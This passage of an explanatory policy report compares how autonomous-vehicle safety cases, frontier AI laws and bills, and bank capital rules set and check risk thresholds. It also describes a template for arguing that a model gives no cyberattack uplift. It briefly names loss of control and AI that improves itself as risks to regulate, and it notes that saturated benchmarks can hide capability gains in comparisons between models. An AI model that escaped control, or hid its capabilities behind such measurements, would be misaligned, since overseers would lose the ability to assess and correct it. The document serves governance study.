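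This is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, measure harm that has already happened. UL 4600 does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses to a failed indicator, from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet.

An indicator can also miss a false claim. In the example, the count leaves out any pedestrian the car never detects, even at 10 metres. To cover such gaps, Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of monitoring that would raise an alarm when a serious failure occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. Good results are also weaker evidence than bad ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a long run without failures usually strengthens a safety case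 only indirectly, when experts review it.

### Who checks the safety case

The development team first assesses its own safety case. An independent assessor then mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, this assessor can be a company employee, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

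The assessor's report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements, but not what is in the safety case. The company doesn't have to publish either document, and it receives no certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that after the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

This protects trade secrets and probably made the standard easier for companies to accept. But if the assessor is an employee and the report stays private, the independence requirement is weaker than it sounds.

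### What Aurora and Waymo publish

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, had a seat on the panel that approved UL 4600. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Koopman's company Edge Case Research, listed Aurora among the standard's supporters. In 2021 Aurora published its own safety case framework, whose main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with five claims, that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. It divides each of these into smaller claims, so readers can see what Aurora thinks it has to prove. In 2025 Aurora said it had completed the safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, and it began driverless deliveries there.

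Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, was more reserved about UL 4600. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it a "suggested standard" and notes that it does not prescribe an overall design process or safety method. Waymo later published its own approach to showing that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The approach groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service.

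| | Aurora | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| **Main claim** | Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads | Absence of unreasonable risk |
| **How the argument is organised** | Five claims about the vehicles and the company | Three groups of hazards |
| **What outsiders can read** | The framework of claims and general safety reports | Papers on its methods, and crash rates compared with estimates for human drivers |
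| **What they mostly can't read** | The full evidence and test protocols | The full evidence and test protocols |

An outsider can see whether one outline omits a topic the other covers, but the outlines don't show whether an Aurora truck is safer than a Waymo car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, found that public information from Waymo, Aurora and Cruise was limited and that most details of their testing were inaccessible.

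Full publication would help, but it wouldn't make companies' figures comparable. In the pedestrian example, a second company could measure late detections at 30 metres instead of 50 and allow 5 per 10,000 instead of 2. Both companies would have answered the same clause with a claim, evidence and an indicator, but nobody could tell from their figures which car was better at detecting pedestrians.

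BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a team that works around the clock to analyse every "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which a car with a problem brings itself to a safe state. BMW reports that all the parameters it monitors are within expected norms. Here too, a reader would need to know which parameters each company monitors and what it considers normal to compare this with another company's statement.

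Fratrik and Nneji said UL 4600 would help engineers think of hazards and make safety assessments more consistent. It plausibly helps engineers think of hazards, since a team that has to consider unforecast snow is less likely to forget it, but nobody seems to have counted how many hazards companies found because of the standard's prompts. Greater consistency is much less certain. Shared questions can make it easier to see which companies have left something out, but companies will still reach different verdicts if each chooses its own measurements and limits.

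### Koopman's case against a single number

Koopman's first reason for standardising the argument was that in 2020 no company had a mass-market self-driving vehicle, and the industry had not settled on a technology or a way to test it. A fixed test might have suited one design and held back a better one.

His other reasons would apply even to a mature technology. In his slides for *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Koopman wrote that "Safe Enough is not a single number", and asked which human driver the comparison should use, when and where. The choice can determine whether a self-driving car appears safer or more dangerous than a human. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles in cities and once per million on motorways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. A self-driving car that uses only motorways and crashes 1.5 times per million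 miles would crash 40% less often than the human average, but 50% more often than humans on the same roads.

An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. In a column for SAE Update, Koopman (2023) imagined that self-driving cars had reduced total deaths to 20,000, but that every victim was a pedestrian while car owners were perfectly safe. He also asked whether people would accept cars that were safer overall but ten times as likely to kill children crossing the street, especially if the company could easily fix the fault.

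Some risks don't appear in crash figures. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. No one could definitively show that these incidents had harmed anyone, but a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine to avoid a crash may put people in a burning building at greater risk.

These are strong objections to using an average crash rate as the only test, but weaker ones to using it as a minimum requirement. A regulator could require a car to have a lower crash rate than human drivers on the same roads, set separate limits on crashes involving pedestrians, and still ask for a safety case. Koopman himself calls "safer than human" a starting point.

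### The case for a common driving test

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, want an independent body to give every self-driving system the same test. They think existing standards, including UL 4600, focus too much on the vehicle's own systems and too little on how it behaves in traffic. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because UL 4600 covers situations such as a crowd spilling into the street at a fire. But it requires only an argument about that situation, and no outside examiner has to watch the car deal with it.

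The proposed test has two parts. The first resembles a human driving test, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The second runs the system in simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash. Neither part requires the examiner to know how the system works, so companies with very different designs can take the same test.

Estimating a crash rate on real roads would take too long. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse. Liu and colleagues instead use importance sampling, making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting the result for this.

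Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles, and the simulation makes it happen once every 100 miles, or 1,000 times as often. In 10,000 simulated miles, the car faces 100 cut-ins and crashes in five. Each simulated crash counts as one-thousandth of a real one, so the estimate is 0.005 crashes per 10,000 miles, or one every two million miles. At the natural rate, the car would have to drive about ten million miles to have five such crashes.

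In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 set situations. Its estimated crash rate in simulated traffic was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The researchers also found that the system stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. A common test can therefore find problems nobody had thought to look for, an advantage that supporters of safety cases often claim for their own method.

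| Situation | Share of test cases with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crossing | 0% | Pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 2.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the lane | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 78.8% | Fail |

*Selected results for Autoware.Universe.*

The verdicts alone would not distinguish crashing in 2.6% of left turns from hitting most pedestrians away from crossings. A pass can also be misleading, as when the system avoided every collision with cars that cut in but overreacted in 81% of those cases. A car that brakes too hard may cause a crash behind it.

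The test was also narrow. It covered daytime driving in good weather with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, and the set situations represented types of crash that make up 63.3% of those in one Michigan county. Liu and colleagues chose them to demonstrate the method, and more situations could be added. Autoware is a research system, so its results say little about commercial robotaxis. (The researchers also tested a Tesla on a track, but in only two situations, both of which it passed.)

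Still, if two companies took the full test, the public could compare their crash rates in the same simulated town. UL 4600 provides no such comparison. As with tests of AI models, the comparison would be fair only if the simulation suited both systems equally well and neither company had trained its software for that town.

### What regulators have added

Governments have started to set the requirements that UL 4600 leaves open, though few have chosen a number.

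| Regime | What is the same for every company | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AV STEP (US)** | A voluntary application process with independent assessment and reporting | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed it in January 2025; newer federal plans emphasise driving tests |
| **Planned US performance rules** | Repeatable tests of driving skills | In preparation |
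| **Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain)** | A level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers | Law since May 2024; the government has aimed for full operation in the second half of 2027 |
| **UN regulation on automated driving** | Audits, testing, a structured safety argument and monitoring in service | Adopted on 24 June 2026; due to take effect in January 2027 |
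| **California's rules** | State permits and reporting of collisions | In force; since July 2026 police have been able to issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws |

The UN regulation is closest to UL 4600. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must give structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also submit to safety audits and report on performance after release, so they can't keep the whole process inside the company. The regulation starts in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The US has endorsed it, but would have to add it to its own rules before American companies were required to follow it.

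Britain has set its required level of safety as that of a "careful and competent" driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A similar standard already applies to careless driving under British law. But the phrase does not specify a crash rate, so officials will still have to decide what evidence is enough.

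The US is moving towards common tests. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule on testing driving skills, which would begin with a request for public comment. NHTSA wants the tests to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", partly because the law requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. A requirement to make a convincing argument would be hard to fit into that system. In September the transport department published a national strategy that includes plans for federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

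### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of her. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had published reports on its approach to safety, covering faults, crashworthiness, passenger safety and operations. Koopman and Widen write that the company tried to portray the crash as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. They reply that a vehicle that has just hit someone should not move until it knows where that person is.

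A good safety case could have helped with this. A prompt about what happens after a crash would have made engineers ask how the car finds an injured person. The company could also have counted how often its cars lost track of pedestrians within a few metres. Such lapses would probably have happened many times without injuring anyone, giving the company a chance to fix the fault.

A crash-rate target would have been less useful. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian before it dragged her, so the event would have counted as one crash whether or not the car moved again. A target that included injury severity would have reflected the difference, but only after she was hurt.

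The aftermath had little to do with either design. Cruise's staff briefed officials the following day without telling them about the dragging. On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports to NHTSA, and separately admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

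Even an excellent safety case could not have made Cruise report the crash honestly. Under UL 4600, a Cruise employee could have assessed the safety case, and the company could have kept the result private. California could act because it eventually obtained the full video and had the power to take away Cruise's permits.

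## What do current laws and bills require?

California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, but each developer decides how much risk is too much. The state could take Cruise's cars off the road because it had issued their permits, but the AI law gives no official a similar power over models. The EU also lets developers decide how much risk to accept at first, though it can intervene later. Some proposals in the US Congress would have the government decide.

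| | Who sets the threshold | Who writes the argument | Who reviews it | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | The developer, which must justify its choice | The developer | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators for many models | The developer must hold back a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. |
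| **California's SB 53** | The developer | The developer | Nobody has to approve it. The state receives summaries of some risk assessments. | Nobody, though the attorney general can seek fines |
| **US federal practice** | The administration, in an unpublished framework | No published requirement | Government testers, and auditors whom developers must hire by 31 December | Officially nobody, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
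| **Britain** | The developer | The developer, voluntarily | The AI Security Institute, if the developer gives it access | Nobody |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | The developer, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| **MONITOR Act (bill)** | The regulator, when it grants or refuses approval | The developer, as the applicant | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, since no advanced model could come out without approval |
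| **SAFE AI Act (discussion draft)** | The government | The developer | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |

*Position in December 2026.*

### The EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

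The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not set an acceptable level of risk. For each of the four, the developer normally defines its own measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must justify these tiers, leave a safety margin, and hold back any model whose risks it judges unacceptable. Anthropic has signed the code, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, so following that policy alone would not meet the code's requirements.

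METR (2025) has published a sample framework that any company can copy. It has developers decide whether a risk is unacceptable based on test results, how someone might use the model to cause harm, and how likely and how large that harm would be. A company that copied METR's wording would still have to decide how likely and how large a harm it would accept.

Suppose developer A sets its biological tier at the point where novices complete 50% of a set of laboratory tasks, and developer B sets its tier at 70%. If novices using a new model complete 60%, the model has reached A's tier but not B's. A would have to treat the model as more dangerous than B would, and both could comply with the code if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

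The AI Office can at least read both companies' reasons and ask B why it needs the higher figure. But a developer sends the office its report on a model at about the time of release and doesn't wait for approval, so the office may not ask until after the model is on sale.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the code also calls for people to interpret its commitments according to their purpose, because AI is changing so fast. This makes it harder for a company to satisfy the wording while ignoring the risk. It also gives officials more discretion, so two of them could read the same commitment differently.

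### Models similar to a safe one

A developer can do less work under the code if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. It doesn't need outside evaluators, for example. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect a material increase in risk from any other change.

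This resembles the FDA's test of substantial equivalence but is stricter. A device maker can compare its product with a competitor's. An AI developer has to know the reference model's design and safeguards in detail, so it will usually have to use one of its own models. The reference model must also normally have gone through the full assessment itself, which should prevent a long chain of comparisons like the one behind the ASR XL hip.

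The code makes an exception for models that were on the market before it came out. They can serve as references without having gone through its assessment, much as devices on sale before 1976 could serve as predicates. The Institute of Medicine's objection to 510(k) therefore applies here too, though the problem is probably smaller for AI, because a developer's newest model will usually score higher than one from early 2025 and so won't qualify.

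The provision depends on benchmarks that can still measure differences between models. If the reference model already gets nearly every question right, a much more capable model can get the same score. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already reached this point, so a developer that relied on such tests could honestly report no increase.

### California, New York and Illinois

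California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident that falls into one of certain categories.

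New York and Illinois have followed California in defining catastrophic harm and leaving the framework to the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These laws specify how large a harm must be but not how probable. One developer could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people as too high, and another could accept it. The risk limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch specified both size and probability.

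*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, attributes this design to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to resolve the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It leaves companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims.

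The trusting is further along than the checking. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Developers can also move faster than the state can revise the law. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general write rules, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final one only has the state's technology department make recommendations to the legislature. (The people who understand these laws are few, and they move around. One of the Carnegie report's authors now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers at OpenAI and another author at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.)

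SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a published promise now has legal force. This also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a developer writes that its safeguards will last 200 hours and they last 195, it has broken its framework. If it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the state would have much more trouble proving a violation.

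SB 53's maximum penalty is small for a large company. It is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

These laws are modest partly because stronger bills failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had generally stalled, while those that mirrored what the industry already did became law. State laws therefore mostly make existing company practice compulsory, which forces careless companies to publish something but doesn't require careful ones to accept less risk.

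### Federal practice since June

The US government has no frontier AI statute like California's, but it has intervened more forcefully. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary system of evaluation and early access. Developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

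On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer to the last question might help explain why Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before the model's release.

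Because of secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether officials applied a common threshold that Anthropic's models crossed and OpenAI's only approached, or decided each case as it came up. Anthropic had to withdraw its models while OpenAI only had to limit one, which could reflect a real difference in danger or inconsistent treatment. There may be good security reasons to hide the test questions, but the government could still say which abilities it tests for and what happens when a model has them.

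*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This could increase scrutiny quickly, but auditors need a standard to judge companies against. Unless the government shares its framework with them, they will probably have to use each company's own policy or their own judgement. Developers will also choose their own auditors, so they can look for lenient ones.

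### Three proposals in Congress

All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on whether the government would also set the safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version would require every very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

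Such a test would apply to every developer but allow some to take more risk than others. Suppose A and C each have a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. A's model passes because it brings benefits worth $10 billion a year. C's model is equally dangerous, but it fails because C has fewer customers and the benefits are worth only $2 billion a year. A verifier would also have to estimate both the expected loss and the benefits, and A would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

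Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the July bill as a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting, meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Such a standard would have companies follow the same procedures nationwide, but it wouldn't require them to meet the same safety limit. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

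Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The decision would be binding, but applicants would face a common threshold only if the regulator used the same criteria for all of them. If it judged each application on its merits, the result would be case-by-case review with the power to block a release. Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Companies might prefer the bill to the present system if it also specified what they had to prove.

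The SAFE AI Act comes closest to common and binding standards. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and government evaluators inside each company would test them before the company used them internally or released them. Under the other two bills, the regulator would depend on outside organisations for this work. ARI (2026) also proposes that government examiners do this work first, with accredited private verifiers helping later, once the market is strong enough for them to resist capture. This would be difficult because governments would need to hire many people whom AI companies also want.

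The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. However, the wording seems to let each company propose its own bound. If one company specified a doubling of progress and another a tripling, CAISI would have to reject one of the bounds or accept different limits for different companies.

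Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. A company that releases a new model every three months would release six in those 18 months. The sponsors, who include one Republican, want to let states go further. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer might then face one national minimum and several stricter state standards.

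### The case for a common scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have the US government sort models into hazard levels and set required safeguards for each. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the hazard scale. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

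The proposal mainly argues that oversight needs a common measure. Without one, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts find it harder to decide who is liable. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report supports part of this argument, because the criticism relied on a stated threshold. But that threshold was Anthropic's own, so examiners can enforce a standard that isn't common. The stronger reason for a common threshold is that a company can redefine its own, as Anthropic did twice in 2026.

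The scale borrows from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Nuclear officials can sort a facility largely by how much of each radioactive material it holds. Nobody can measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack this way, and that ability may change when someone connects the model to better tools. The nuclear system also combines uniform thresholds with case-by-case review, since operators of the more hazardous facilities have to write a safety analysis that the department must approve.

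Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, were a similar scheme on a small scale. A government might also find fixed lists of controls too rigid, as Anthropic did, and would probably take longer than a company to rewrite them. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in rules that were easier to change.

British MPs have made a different argument for common limits, that the government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The first is that Britain has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds.

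This argument applies even if companies are better than regulators at measuring risk. A biological attack would harm people who had never used B's model or agreed to B's safety framework, so it is hard to see why B should decide for them what chance of an attack is tolerable.

The committee also points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nobody has to act. A defined limit would clarify their disagreement, but the committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model as a separate gap. The measures it wants include laws aimed at known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and it says regulation has to become more flexible. So it wants the government to define acceptable risk without relying on fixed rules for everything.

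### The case for flexibility

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote after the veto of SB 1047, set out the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 later adopted. The experts wanted to reduce serious risks without losing the benefits of innovation. They were open to thresholds but advised lawmakers to make them easy to revise, including the choice of what to measure. The EU's compute threshold, which is becoming outdated, shows why thresholds need revision.

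A common test is also hard to write before anyone knows how to measure the risk. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for federal rules and said the proposal's most important requirements relied on methods that did not yet exist. There were no agreed metrics for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and no established supply of certified assessors. The institute expected these to take years to build. The six-month deadline for the hazard scale therefore looks unrealistic, except perhaps for a first version covering the risks researchers understand best.

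These are good objections to fixing the tests now, but weaker objections to fixing the acceptable level of risk. A government could decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount, and let developers argue about how to show that a model meets that limit. Compliance would be hard to check at first, but A and B could no longer each choose a different limit. SB 53 produces useful evidence about how companies assess risk, but more evidence alone won't settle how much danger the public should have to accept.

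Amodei's position doesn't fully match either side. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), in June he called for tests and audits like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, and said the government should block or reverse releases that "do not meet high standards of safety". In November he proposed five principles for legislation: requirements to assess risk, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing the frontier as a whole.

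Governments could apply the first three while letting each company write its own argument. The two on speed would be much harder to leave to individual companies. If company A limited itself to doubling the pace of progress and company B chose to triple it, A would fall behind and come under pressure to raise its limit. Anthropic gave that reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

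## Can common thresholds and case-by-case review be combined?

Banks have worked under a combined system since the 2000s. Regulators set one minimum capital ratio but let large banks argue for their own ways of measuring risk. A government would be doing much the same if it fixed an acceptable level of AI risk and let each developer show how it met that level. Bank regulators have also given many banks the same problem and measured how far their answers differed.

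### Banks' own risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. To work out how much it needs, the bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million of risk-weighted assets. If the minimum ratio is 8%, the bank needs €4 million of capital for that loan.

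Most banks take their risk weights from the regulator's standard method. With a supervisor's approval, a bank can instead use its own models to estimate such things as the chance that a borrower will default. These models should be more accurate, but lower risk weights save the bank money. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks therefore have an incentive to minimise them. (The committee writes international standards for bank regulation.)

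The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. As a result, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% on a common benchmark could have reported anything from 8% to 12%, although *Do not blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) notes that 22 of the 32 would have been within one percentage point of the benchmark.

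The banks disagreed most about governments, possibly because governments rarely default and so provide little data. AI developers have even less data on catastrophes. If they resemble the banks, developers A and B may each know which of their own models are more dangerous, but A may call a risk "low" that B would call "moderate".

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes another exercise, in which 17 banks used their models on identical hypothetical trading portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the resulting capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the average. When the committee recalculated one of the main risk measures using the same length of past data and the same choices on two other technical points for every bank, the variation fell by about a third. An AI regulator that fixed a few obvious assumptions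 might also get only part of the comparability it wanted. The committee didn't want to remove every difference, because identical models could make the financial system less stable.

Supervisors also examined the models one by one. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank's review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. Arnal and Lannoo say that material differences between banks remained. Case-by-case review by a regulator with legal powers and a large staff therefore corrected many errors but didn't make the banks' figures fully comparable.

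### The output floor

In December 2017 the committee's oversight body agreed on a limit called the output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but if they put its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, it must use the 72.5% figure instead.

| Bank's own model | Standard method | Figure the bank must use | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 6.4 |
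| 50 | 100 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 100 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| 76 | 140 | 101.5 | 8.12 |

*The last row is the committee's own example, as Arnal and Lannoo give it.*

Banks must also disclose their standardised figures, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). This lets outsiders compare two banks on one scale even when neither has reached the floor.

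Critics usually object that the floor removes the reward for accuracy. A bank whose model gives 50 gains nothing from building a better one that gives 40. In GlobalCapital's *Capital rules for securitizations*, Simon Hills of the British Bankers' Association warned that banks might stop investing in approved models. The floor can also encourage risk. Suppose two loans have the same standard weight, but the bank's model rates one as much riskier. A bank already at the floor needs the same extra capital for either, so it may prefer the riskier loan, which pays more interest.

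*Banks' internal rating models*, a paper for the European Parliament, also warns of side effects from output floors and considers floors on inputs more promising. An input floor might set the lowest chance of default a bank can assume for any borrower. The 2017 reforms included both kinds of floor.

The output floor may be most useful during booms. In *Macroeconomic dynamics of the output floor*, Acosta-Smith, Bassanin and Sabuga find in an economic model that the floor counteracts a tendency for banks' risk estimates to fall in those periods. AI developers' risk estimates could fall in the same way after a few years without a disaster. Arnal and Lannoo say there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. But the EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to the full 72.5% in 2030, so nobody has yet seen its full effect there. In March 2026, US regulators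 instead proposed removing most internal models for credit risk and keeping them mainly for trading.

A floor also needs a standard figure that all firms calculate in the same way. In the trading exercise, banks used their own models to calculate a "standardised" charge that served as a floor for one group of complex products, and as a result it varied more than any other measure for that group. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake by letting developers run the common test with their own software.

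### Five combinations for AI

An AI regulator has at least five ways to combine the two approaches, and it could use several at once.

| Design | What the reviewer can still learn | What outsiders can compare |
|---|---|---|
| **Common floor with free argument above it** | Everything in each safety case | Whether each developer meets the minimum |
| **Common claims and tests with free argument** | Why a developer thinks its results show that the system is safe | Results on the same tests |
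| **Shared template** | The developer's own tests and evidence | Which steps of the argument each developer has supported |
| **Regulator's list of judgement calls** | The reasons for each choice | The choices, but not how safe they make the system |
| **Published decisions that bind later ones** | Full detail about the first case of each kind | Whether similar evidence got similar verdicts |

A common floor works like the output floor for banks. Every model has to meet the minimum, however good its developer's argument is. Developer C can't excuse a failure to stop well-known attacks by pointing to its good monitoring. Developers above the floor could be as hard to compare as they are now, unless the regulator also publishes their scores.

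Common claims and tests allow closer comparison. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold, or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. They want future standards to make those links explicit. In the earlier example of the EU code, A set its biological tier at 50% of the laboratory tasks and B set its tier at 70%. If both say their figure corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of an attack, they disagree about a fact, which reviewers can investigate. If A says one in a million and B says one in 10,000, they may accept different levels of risk, and the government has to settle that.

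Templates standardise the steps of the argument, whereas UL 4600's prompts mostly standardise its topics. The best-known AI template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), came from GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It sets out an argument that a model can't significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first lists ways to cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical person with no security training who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Finally, the developer shows that the model doesn't raise this person's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

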